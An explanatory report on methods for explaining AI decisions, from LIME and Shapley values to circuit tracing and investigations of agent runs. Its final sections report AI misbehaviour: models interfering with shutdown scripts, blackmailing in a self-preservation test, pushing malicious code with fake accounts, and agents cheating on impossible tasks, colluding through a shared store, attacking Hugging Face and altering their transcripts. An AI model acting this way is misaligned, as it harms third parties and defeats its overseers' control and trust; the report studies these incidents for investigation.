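LIME gives different answers for the two systems, but they depend on the kernel width. Suppose each row of the table enters the fit once. A copy with one replaced value has weight $w$ and the copy with both replaced has weight $w^2$, which follows from LIME's formula if $D^2$ counts the replaced values. Each factor then gets a coefficient of $1/(1+w)$ under system A and $w/(1+w)$ under system B. At $w = 0.5$ these are 0.67 and 0.33. In a very wide neighbourhood both approach 0.5, the Shapley value. In a very narrow one they approach 1 under system A and 0 under system B, so LIME would rate both factors as irrelevant under system B, although together they caused the refusal. Removing one input at a time fails in the same way when either of two inputs is enough to produce the decision.

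An attribution for a score can also mislead about the decision based on it. In another example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, a system acts when its score reaches 1. Three inputs together bring the score to 22, with Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10. The third input has the largest value but can never change the decision, because the first two produce a score of 2 without it, and it adds nothing when both of them are absent. Computing the values for the decision instead of the score solves the problem in this example, but not in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions of four or more inputs, an irrelevant input can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

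### What the analyst has to choose

The kernel width sets the size of the neighbourhood. If distance squared is the number of altered entries, a width of 2 gives a weight of 0.78 to a copy with one altered entry and 0.08 to a copy with ten. A width of 1 gives them weights of 0.37 and 0.00005. With forty entries and LIME's original sampling scheme, only about 600 of the 5,000 copies would have a weight above 0.01 at a width of 1, so the fit would depend on few cases and vary more between runs. A wide neighbourhood, however, mixes in applicants whom the system treats differently. *Green LIME* (2025) reports that researchers still disagree about how to set the width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) finds that LIME and local Shapley values both have difficulty detecting the locally important inputs when a model applies different rules in different regions.

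Shapley values depend on the background set, because it determines what the applicant is compared with. Suppose again that a model adds 0.04 for each missed payment and that she missed two. If the average applicant missed one, her missed payments are credited with 0.04. When she is compared with approved applicants, who missed 0.5 on average, the credit is 0.06. When she is compared with other refused applicants, who missed 2.5 on average, it is −0.02, as if her missed payments had helped her. Each figure is correct for its own comparison, so an attribution is incomplete without its background set. Counterfactual explanations involve a similar choice. Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that comparing an applicant with the average income may satisfy a manager, while the applicant may need a comparison with similar people who got the loan.

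Like TREPAN, both methods can create impossible cases. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives the example of a birth date later than a graduation date. The system's training data may have contained nothing similar, and Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022) argue in *Variable importance without impossible data* that nobody should trust an explanation that relies on the system's outputs for such cases.

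The analyst also decides what counts as an input. Many models take a fact such as occupation as several yes-or-no columns. If the program alters these columns separately, it creates applicants with two occupations or none, and it splits the credit for occupation among the columns. For images, LIME usually keeps or greys out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no set of patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

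Later events cannot settle these choices. They can show whether a forecast was accurate, but, as *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* observes, not whether LIME or SHAP better explained a past decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this leaves room for whoever gives the explanation to pick the settings that suit them.

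### How much the answer changes between runs

Even with fixed settings, LIME's random sampling can change the explanation from one run to the next. *Green LIME* says this instability has become the most frequent criticism of the method, which Ribeiro and colleagues had called "fairly robust to sampling noise".

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the problem for Kernel SHAP. They trained a neural network to predict serious payment problems from ten inputs, using 45,000 records from the public data set Give Me Some Credit. They explained each of 9,000 held-out predictions five times, keeping the network and the case the same but drawing a new random background of 100 rows each time. The leading input, meaning the one with the largest attribution, differed in 42.9% of comparisons between pairs of runs. For 67.7% of borrowers, it was not the same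 in all five runs. On German Credit, a much smaller data set, the leading input differed in only 4.4% of pairs.

The changing background probably caused the disagreement on the larger data set, because the budget was large enough to cover all 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs. With 1,600 background rows instead of 100, the share of comparisons in which the top three inputs differed fell from 49% to 19%. The attributions changed little. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many inputs had small, nearly equal values, so a slight shift was enough to reorder them. But an applicant who receives a list of her three main reasons for refusal sees only their order, not the values.

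A confident prediction from the network did not guarantee a stable explanation. The network gave one German applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but no input ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The credit assigned to existing loans ranged from 0.004 to 0.084. This case was unusual, because the typical applicant in that data set had three inputs that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

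Attributions can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with 100 cluster centres that summarise the data, the runs varied much less. But for a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three inputs differed from those computed with the full background in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. The researchers recommend running the method several times and reporting the range of each attribution and of its rank. This is slow, since one run over the 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

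### When only past decisions remain

By 2026 the bank can run LIME or Kernel SHAP only on its global surrogate, so the result would explain the surrogate rather than the original model. The bank could also fit a linear model to real applicants who resemble her, but with forty inputs, few do so closely.

Non-identifiability can also recur. Systems A and B differ only in how they treat people with one of the two problems. If the table held no such people, the bank could not tell an applicant whether paying off her debt would have been enough. Thirty approved applicants with low incomes and modest debts would be evidence for system A, though some other input might explain their approvals.

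Mase and colleagues propose a method, Cohort Shapley, that uses only observed cases and therefore needs no queries. It replaces $v(S)$ with the average recorded output for past applicants who resemble this one on the inputs in $S$. Consider again the model that refused people by postal district although income fitted its decisions equally well, and suppose that it refused a tenth of all applicants. That rate of 0.1 rises to 1 among applicants who resemble her in income, in district or in both. Cohort Shapley gives each input

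$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.45$$

Kernel SHAP, run on the working model, would have given the district 0.9 and income nothing.

Mase and colleagues regard this as an advantage in fairness work, where an investigator may want to attribute part of a decision to race even if the model never received race as an input. It is a drawback for an applicant who wants to know what the model used. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) acknowledges that the result also depends on how the analyst defines "resemble". Computation time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, although Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) offer a much faster approximation in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*.

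*ExplainerPFN* (2026) instead describes a model trained in advance to estimate attributions from only a table of inputs and predictions. This model returns the most probable attributions for the table, given its training examples, and is not designed to recover the Shapley values of any specific model. If the old model was unusual, as one that refused people by postal district might be, the estimate could miss the feature that the applicant has grounds to contest.

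## How can a large language model be explained through another model?

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Suppose the bank rents one from another company to sort customers' letters into complaints and ordinary enquiries. The refused applicant writes to complain, the model classes her letter as an enquiry, and nobody investigates. To explain the mistake with LIME or Kernel SHAP, the bank would submit many copies of her letter, each with different words deleted, and record how the model's answer changed.

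The bank pays for every query. Liu and colleagues use 1,000 altered copies per explanation, so explaining 50 letters takes 50,000 queries. They estimate that this costs more than $100 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. That is about $2 a letter, which is trivial in a dispute over one decision but adds up over thousands. Paying more also doesn't help if the model's owner limits queries or has withdrawn the model.

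Researchers therefore use another model to explain the target model. They explain a cheaper language model and apply the explanation to the target, fit a readable model to the target's answers, or rebuild part of the target's computation from readable components.

### Borrowing an explanation from a cheaper model

Because different language models often behave alike on the same input, Liu and colleagues save money by running LIME or Kernel SHAP on a cheap model and using the result to explain an expensive one. The cheap model is a proxy but not a surrogate, and its resemblance to the target is only a hypothesis, so the method includes two checks.

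One check covers the whole task, such as sorting letters, and takes place once. For a sample of cases, the investigator explains both models and measures how well each explanation predicts the expensive model's answers to the altered copies. Let $q_i^{\text{proxy}}$ and $q_i^{\text{direct}}$ be the shares of answers that the borrowed and the direct explanation get right for case $i$. The test uses the difference

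$$d_i = q_i^{\text{proxy}} - 0.9\, q_i^{\text{direct}}$$

If the direct explanation gets 92% right and the borrowed explanation gets 85% right, $d_i$ is 0.85 − 0.828, or 0.022. The investigator adds cases until a 99% confidence interval for the average $d_i$ lies entirely above or entirely below zero. The proxy passes if the interval is above zero. It fails if the interval is below zero or if the test is still undecided after 50 cases.

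The other check is whether both models give the same answer to the original input in each case that needs explaining. If they don't, the investigator has to explain the large model directly.

Liu and colleagues tested this on twelve models: two versions of GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, two Llama 3.1 models and seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. The main tasks were judging whether 2,210 sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, answering 1,321 multiple-choice exam questions, and writing short answers to 200 questions that people had typed into Google. For GPT-4o, explanations taken from two small Qwen models had over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed directly on GPT-4o. On average, 98.9% of the proxies that the screening approved met the threshold, although with LIME it rejected more than a fifth of the proxies that would have met it.

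Some proxies predict the target model much better than others. On the film reviews, LIME explanations of Qwen 7B correctly predicted 89.3% of GPT-4o's answers to altered sentences. Explanations of Llama 70B, a model ten times the size, predicted 81.1%. Explanations of the smallest Qwen model predicted only 26.4%, which is worse than a coin toss, but they predicted 98.8% of that model's own answers. A model that gives nearly the same answer to everything would produce this pattern, because it is very easy to explain but useless for investigating GPT-4o.

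The paper's headline saving is 88.2%, but the saving depends on the task. These are the figures for explaining GPT-4o with LIME, using proxies that passed the screening and that the investigator also pays to query:

| Task | Average saving | Saving with the cheapest suitable proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89% | 90% |
| Exam questions | 71% | 79% |
| Short answers | 82% | 87% |

The saving is probably smallest for exam questions because the models disagree more often on hard questions, and every disagreement leads to a direct explanation at full price. The screening also costs money because it can take up to 50 direct explanations. For a set of 50, that worst case would use all 50,000 queries the method was supposed to avoid. With a single disputed letter and a working model, the bank should pay for the direct explanation.

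The method could be more useful after a model is no longer available, because checking an individual case requires only the recorded answer, which the bank has on file. But someone must have screened the proxy for that task while the target was still running.

A proxy is admissible if it agrees with the target, but this is a weak condition because the two models can agree for different reasons. Suppose both class a letter as a complaint, the target because of the word "unfair" and the proxy because of the word "refused". The check passes, but the proxy's explanation names the wrong word. The screening would catch this if it happened often enough to lower the average, but it can't show whether the explanation is right for this particular letter. An investigator who can still query the target could delete the word that the proxy relies on and see whether the target's answer changes, which takes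 one query instead of 1,000.

The threshold is also lenient. If direct explanations predict 90% of the target's answers, a borrowed one can pass by predicting 81%. An explanation that never predicts a change will also score well if most altered copies get the same answer as the original.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence by using the explanations to edit a prompt. Users often put worked examples into a prompt to show a model what they want. The researchers added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews fell below 80%, then removed every example that had negative credit in an explanation. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% with borrowed explanations and 94.2% with direct ones, compared with 87.1% when they removed examples at random. The borrowed explanations had therefore identified examples that affected GPT-4o.

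All twelve models date from 2024. For the reviews and exam questions, the researchers read the answer from the first token the model produced, so they did not test models that write out long reasoning before answering. They expect small and large models to resemble each other less on tasks that require complex reasoning.

### Fitting a readable model to the answers

A regulator may care more about how a model treats a whole class of people than about one letter. The investigator can then make up suitable cases, collect the model's answers and fit a surrogate to them. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors each, asked every model ten times for each patient's risk of heart disease within ten years, and fitted a linear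 regression to the answers.

This design avoids the missing inputs that undermined the reconstructions of COMPAS, because the prompt contained everything the model received about a patient. Han and colleagues also drew each risk factor independently, so that an effect of blood pressure, for example, could not be mistaken for an effect of age. However, drawing the factors independently also produced some implausible patients, such as a person without diabetes whose blood sugar is in the diabetic range.

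Their clearest finding concerns race. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product. An equation from 2009 raised the estimate by 15.9% for Black patients. A 2021 version dropped this adjustment after researchers rejected the use of race as a biological category. Han and colleagues asked the three models to estimate kidney function for 20,000 invented patients and fitted an equation of the same form to the answers:

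| Model | Estimate for a Black patient compared with an otherwise identical white patient |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.3% higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8% higher |

An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. Because the researchers assigned race at random, the differences can't be due to another feature of the patients. But they are averages, so they don't show how a model treated any particular patient.

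In the regressions for heart disease, diabetes added 14.6 percentage points of risk in the copy of GPT-4, 8.3 in the copy of Claude and 4.9 in the copy of Gemini, which are large differences. The difference between Claude and GPT-4 on waist-hip ratio is small in absolute terms, though Han and colleagues stress that the coefficient was 9.3 times as large for Claude. The middle half of participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, have ratios between 0.80 and 0.93, and across that range the risk estimated by the copy of Claude rises by only half a percentage point.

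The linear regressions accounted for between 68% and 88% of the variation in the models' answers. They are inaccurate for healthy people because a straight line cannot level off as risk approaches zero. For a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, with no relevant illness, a blood pressure of 120 over 75 and ordinary laboratory results, the published formula for GPT-4 gives a risk of about minus 11%. The formula therefore cannot explain what GPT-4 would answer about her.

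Han and colleagues evaluated the surrogates mainly by testing how well they predicted heart attacks and strokes among 357,113 UK Biobank participants. All three did slightly better than an established medical risk score. This doesn't test the surrogates as explanations, because a formula can predict illness well and still copy a language model badly. The researchers also present the surrogates' smoothly varying estimates as an advantage over the language models' answers, which cluster around particular values. For anyone who has to explain an answer from GPT-4, this smoothing hides part of the model's behaviour.

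Letters and reviews have no ready-made list of inputs for a regression, so the surrogate needs some other readable unit. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025), in *Learning to Explain*, use sentences. Their system, ProtoSurE, is a surrogate that copies how a language model sorts texts into categories. It works as follows:

1. It splits the text into sentences and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
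2. It compares each sentence with a small set of learned prototypes, usually between 10 and 100. To make a prototype readable, it shows the training sentence closest to it.
3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight for each category and adds up the results. The category with the highest total wins.

In an illustration from the paper, the surrogate classifies a hotel review as positive. A sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype for cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the positive category, so the sentence contributes 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87. Praise for the front desk contributes 0.70 and a remark about breakfast 0.45, for a total of 2.02. A reader can check the sum and see which sentence contributed most to the surrogate's classification.

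Wei and colleagues tested ProtoSurE on four language models and four sets of texts. On average, it gave the same answer as the language model in 89.6% of cases, but agreement varied widely. It was 98.6% with Qwen 2.5 and hotel reviews, and 70.2% with a small Llama model and encyclopedia entries. The surrogate needs few examples, usually reaching 80% to 85% agreement with 128 texts.

The researchers also tested the explanations by removing sentences and checking whether the language models' answers changed. Removing the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked highest changed the answer in 18.7% of cases, compared with 15.8% for integrated gradients, an attribution method that uses the model's internals. A good explanation can still score low on this test, because a very positive review remains positive without its strongest sentence. ProtoSurE had the best average rank of the five methods compared,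 but the other four score tokens, so the researchers had to add up those scores to get one for each sentence.

All four language models had open weights, which anyone can download. During training, ProtoSurE also used token importance scores that Wei and colleagues computed from the models' internals. Leaving these scores out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point, so the method should also work on a closed model with queries alone, although they did not test this. The surrogate has a more basic limitation because it ignores the order of sentences and adds up their contributions. If a customer writes "I was told my application was perfect. That was a lie.", the surrogate cannot represent how the second sentence reverses the first.

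### Replacing part of the network with readable parts

The owner of a language model can examine its internal computations. A typical model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result. Examining neurons one by one is not very useful because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

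Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the MLP blocks. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The substitute consists of millions of units called features. Only a hundred or so are active on a typical token, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. Training minimises

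$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, P$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the original block in layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the features' reconstruction of it, and $P$ is a penalty that grows with the number and strength of the active features. As with a decision tree fitted to loan decisions, $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and readability. The difference is that the surrogate has to match the intermediate steps of the computation as well as the final answer.

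The researchers then replaced the MLP blocks of a small 18-layer language model with the features and left attention unchanged. With 10 million features, this *replacement model* predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the test used only those that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that gives a different answer half the time cannot explain a particular answer.

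For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error terms. If a block's output was 5.0 and the features supplied 4.4, an error term adds the missing 0.6. They also fix the attention patterns at the values recorded for that prompt. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly because it was built to, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The share of the computation that depends on error terms is more informative, because nobody can interpret those terms. On a standard measure, the largest set of features had a reconstruction error of 11.5% in the small model and 21.7% in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

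With attention fixed, the effects of one feature on another add up, so the researchers can draw a graph of what led to the answer. The full graph can have millions of connections. They remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

Their graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku has several paths. Some features estimate the total, while others work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two and answers 95. To test this account, the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the original model. It answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong final digit, as the graph would suggest. The tests also showed the account's limits. The final 8 made it seem that the model had added 9 to itself, but when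 the researchers suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, not the 92 that would come from adding 6 to itself.

More systematic tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs correlated with the effect of switching features off in the original model (rank correlation 0.72). When the researchers made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

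Many graphs don't explain much. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of unofficial notes on the research, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which the graphs were essentially useless because the important step took place in attention, which the method treats as given. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The researchers could use the graph to trace the answer to features that mark B as correct, but not to explain how the model had identified B as correct. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious software written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Error terms accounted for almost everything in the graph at those words, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its origin.

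In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, software for applying the method to popular open-weight models (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can also change features and observe the effect on the output. The software works only with models for which someone has already trained a set of features, and that training is expensive.

An outsider could use these tools to trace an open model in place of a closed one, but would then rely on two stand-ins: the features for the open model, and the open model for the closed one. Some evidence suggests that internal steps carry over between models. Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure for addition in their small model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but both models came from the same company, and addition is an unusually simple task.

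### Access and the claims it supports

| Method | Access to the target system | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation borrowed from a cheaper model | Thousands of queries for the screening, then the target's answer to each case | Which parts of an input probably influenced the answer | Whether the two models relied on the same parts in this case |
| Surrogate fitted to the target's answers | From about a hundred answers to hundreds of thousands | How answers vary with chosen inputs, on average | Why the target gave one particular answer, and the effect of anything the surrogate cannot represent |
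| Replacement model with readable features | Weights and activations, plus expensive training | Which internal steps contributed to one answer, if changing them in the original has the predicted effect | How attention selected the information, and whatever passes through error terms |

A method that uses more access to the model is not better for every question. If the applicant suspects that the bank's model overlooks complaints in imperfect English, tracing the computation on her letter would take a lot of work and reveal little about how the model handles other people's letters. The bank could write several thousand pairs of letters that differ only in the quality of the English and compare the model's answers, much as Han and colleagues did with race. If she wants to know which words led the model to misfile her own letter, the bank should query the model directly and use a screened proxy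 only if the model is no longer available.

If she asks how the model processed those words, only a company with access to the weights can investigate. It may find nothing useful, and it should test any explanation it finds by intervening in the original model. The bank, which only rents the model, could not repeat that test.

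## How is an AI agent's conduct explained once the run is over?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The result of each step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose the bank replaces the model that sorts its letters with an agent that handles complaints from start to finish. The agent reads the refused applicant's letter, retrieves her file, looks up the bank's policy and requests her payment record from another agent at a credit agency. After forty steps, it closes her case without notifying any employee.

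A surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs, such as the letter and the closed case, would reveal little about what happened in between. Copying the agent step by step isn't promising either. Even if a surrogate predicted each step correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would reproduce all forty steps in only 45% of runs. Part of the explanation may also lie outside the agent, for instance in a misleading message from the credit agency's agent.

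To explain a run, investigators can read the record of the agent's actions, read the reasoning the model wrote as it worked, or replay the case with one element changed.

### Actions, written reasoning and replay

The record of actions is the best evidence of what an agent did. It might show that the bank's agent never opened the applicant's income statement, though it wouldn't show why. Records can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. After Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of runs, and identified three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company found them a few weeks later while assembling material for METR.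 Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. The bank's agent might have written, "The customer has not sent proof of income, so I can close this." The agent might have closed the case whatever it wrote, so this sentence may not explain the decision, even though it appears to.

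An investigator can test this by adding proof of income to the file, leaving everything else unchanged and running the agent again. Researchers at Google DeepMind used this approach in 2025 to study apparent shutdown resistance. In earlier tests, some models had interfered with a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished their tasks. The models might have had a drive to keep running, or they might have put the instruction to finish their tasks ahead of a conflicting instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the interference stopped. This favours the second explanation, although the models could also have a weak preference for staying on that an explicit order overrides.

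### Restarting a run many times

One replay is weak evidence because language models usually generate text partly at random. The same agent may close the case in one run and refer it to an employee in the next. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that investigators should study the range of runs that could have followed from a given point. Their method, resampling, keeps the text up to a chosen sentence, discards the rest and has the model continue from there many times.

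Suppose the bank's agent closes the case in 70 of 100 continuations that keep the sentence about proof of income, and in 66 of 100 that start with a different sentence. Then the sentence probably had little effect on the decision. With 100 runs of each kind, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Macar and colleagues measure the effect of sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

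Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of outcomes when the sentence $S_i$ stays in, and $p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$ is the distribution when the model replaces it with a sentence $T_i$ that has a different meaning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

They applied this to a test scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence of reasoning. Some sentences gave an obvious motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

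The model may restate such a sentence a few lines after it is deleted, so the researchers repeated the deletion until the idea stayed out, and measured the effect only in continuations where it never reappeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four deletions, fewer than any other type of sentence required. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two equally likely outcomes, 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email about the victim's affair, mattered more.

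Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were closer to rationalisations than to causes. The experiment is good evidence about the statements but weaker evidence about self-preservation itself, since deleting sentences would not remove a tendency that the model acquired in training.

In the same study, the researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. The rate of blackmail barely changed when they wrote the sentences by hand or took them from another model or context. The effects were much larger when they had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the intended meaning, and in some cases this eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text they would not have produced at that point. So when a handwritten edit changes nothing, the reason may simply be that the edit didn't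 fit.

### Causes that the written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can also omit something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more common. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

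They then copied the opening of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this, adding the next sentence of the reasoning each time. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently biased many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

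The written reasoning was a cause of the answer, since it shifted the answer even without the hint. But it wasn't a faithful explanation, because it left out the professor. Checking whether the reasoning leads to the answer can't reveal this kind of omission, so the investigator has to suspect the missing cause and vary it to see whether the answer changes.

That matters most when discrimination is suspected. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using identical résumés under names stereotypically associated with Black or white men or women. Models almost never mention ethnicity or sex in such reasoning. The researchers generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each résumé and name, restarted each one once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, strongly lowered the chance of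 an interview. The researchers could then compare how often each kind of remark appeared for different names. An investigator at the bank could use the same design to check whether the agent questions the honesty of applicants from certain postal districts more often, even if its reasoning never mentions the district.

### When a rerun is a fair proxy

A rerun can unintentionally differ from the original run. The investigator needs the same version of the model, the same instructions and tools, and the same information at each step, but websites change, and another agent may reply differently the second time. A sensible first check is to rerun the case unchanged. If the bank's agent closes the complaint in only 2 of 100 unchanged reruns, either the original run had a rare outcome or the reconstruction has left something out.

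An incident from July 2026 shows what replays can add. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a task that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most closely studied run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it.

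Anthropic replayed that run with alterations, and Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports the results. The model began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when the researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this persistence "momentum" and attributes it to the model's progress notes, in which it treated its chosen approach as already validated.

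The high rate in unaltered replays makes them a reasonable proxy for the original run, and the fall to 13% is too large to dismiss. The rise from 2% to 5% is harder to interpret. The model may have been insensitive to the evidence by then, or the inserted material may have had little effect for the reason Macar and colleagues found with handwritten sentences.

Using a different model as a proxy is riskier than rerunning the original. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, their good behaviour would be a poor guide to how they act in real use, and an even poorer guide to why Mythos 5 acted as it did. A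 related model can suggest an explanation, but investigators have to test that explanation on the original. The original model may also recognise a test when it is rerun, which can distort the results, especially if the reconstruction looks artificial.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators could not rerun the main model. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model, which OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could query and used mainly to analyse the records.

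The incident began with a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a shared software store where they could leave each other messages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

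The investigators came for two days at the end of July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators tried to trace 15 messages about Hugging Face on the message board to the agents that had written them, and succeeded with only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them.

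Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the full set twelve times, each time for one type of conduct. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none that did and between three and six that considered it. Other searches, some on small samples, found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but rarely held back because of it. Agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts. Every alteration the investigators found was a small test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

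To study motive, the investigators had AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several labels.

| Reason for joining, as labelled from the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
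| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysts judged that around 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scoring program, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, whereas earlier reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions.

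The agents' actions support this conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, so stolen answers would have added little. They held back because they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI had not switched on any such check. However, the table counts stated reasons, which may be incomplete or rationalised. The investigators had no time to inspect the labels in detail, and they say that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. A more direct test would have been to replay the run, tell the agents at the start that nobody would check their method, and count how many still joined the attack.

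The AI analysts were another weakness. They produced over a thousand pages, too much for three people to verify. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators expect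 that some errors remain, but say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

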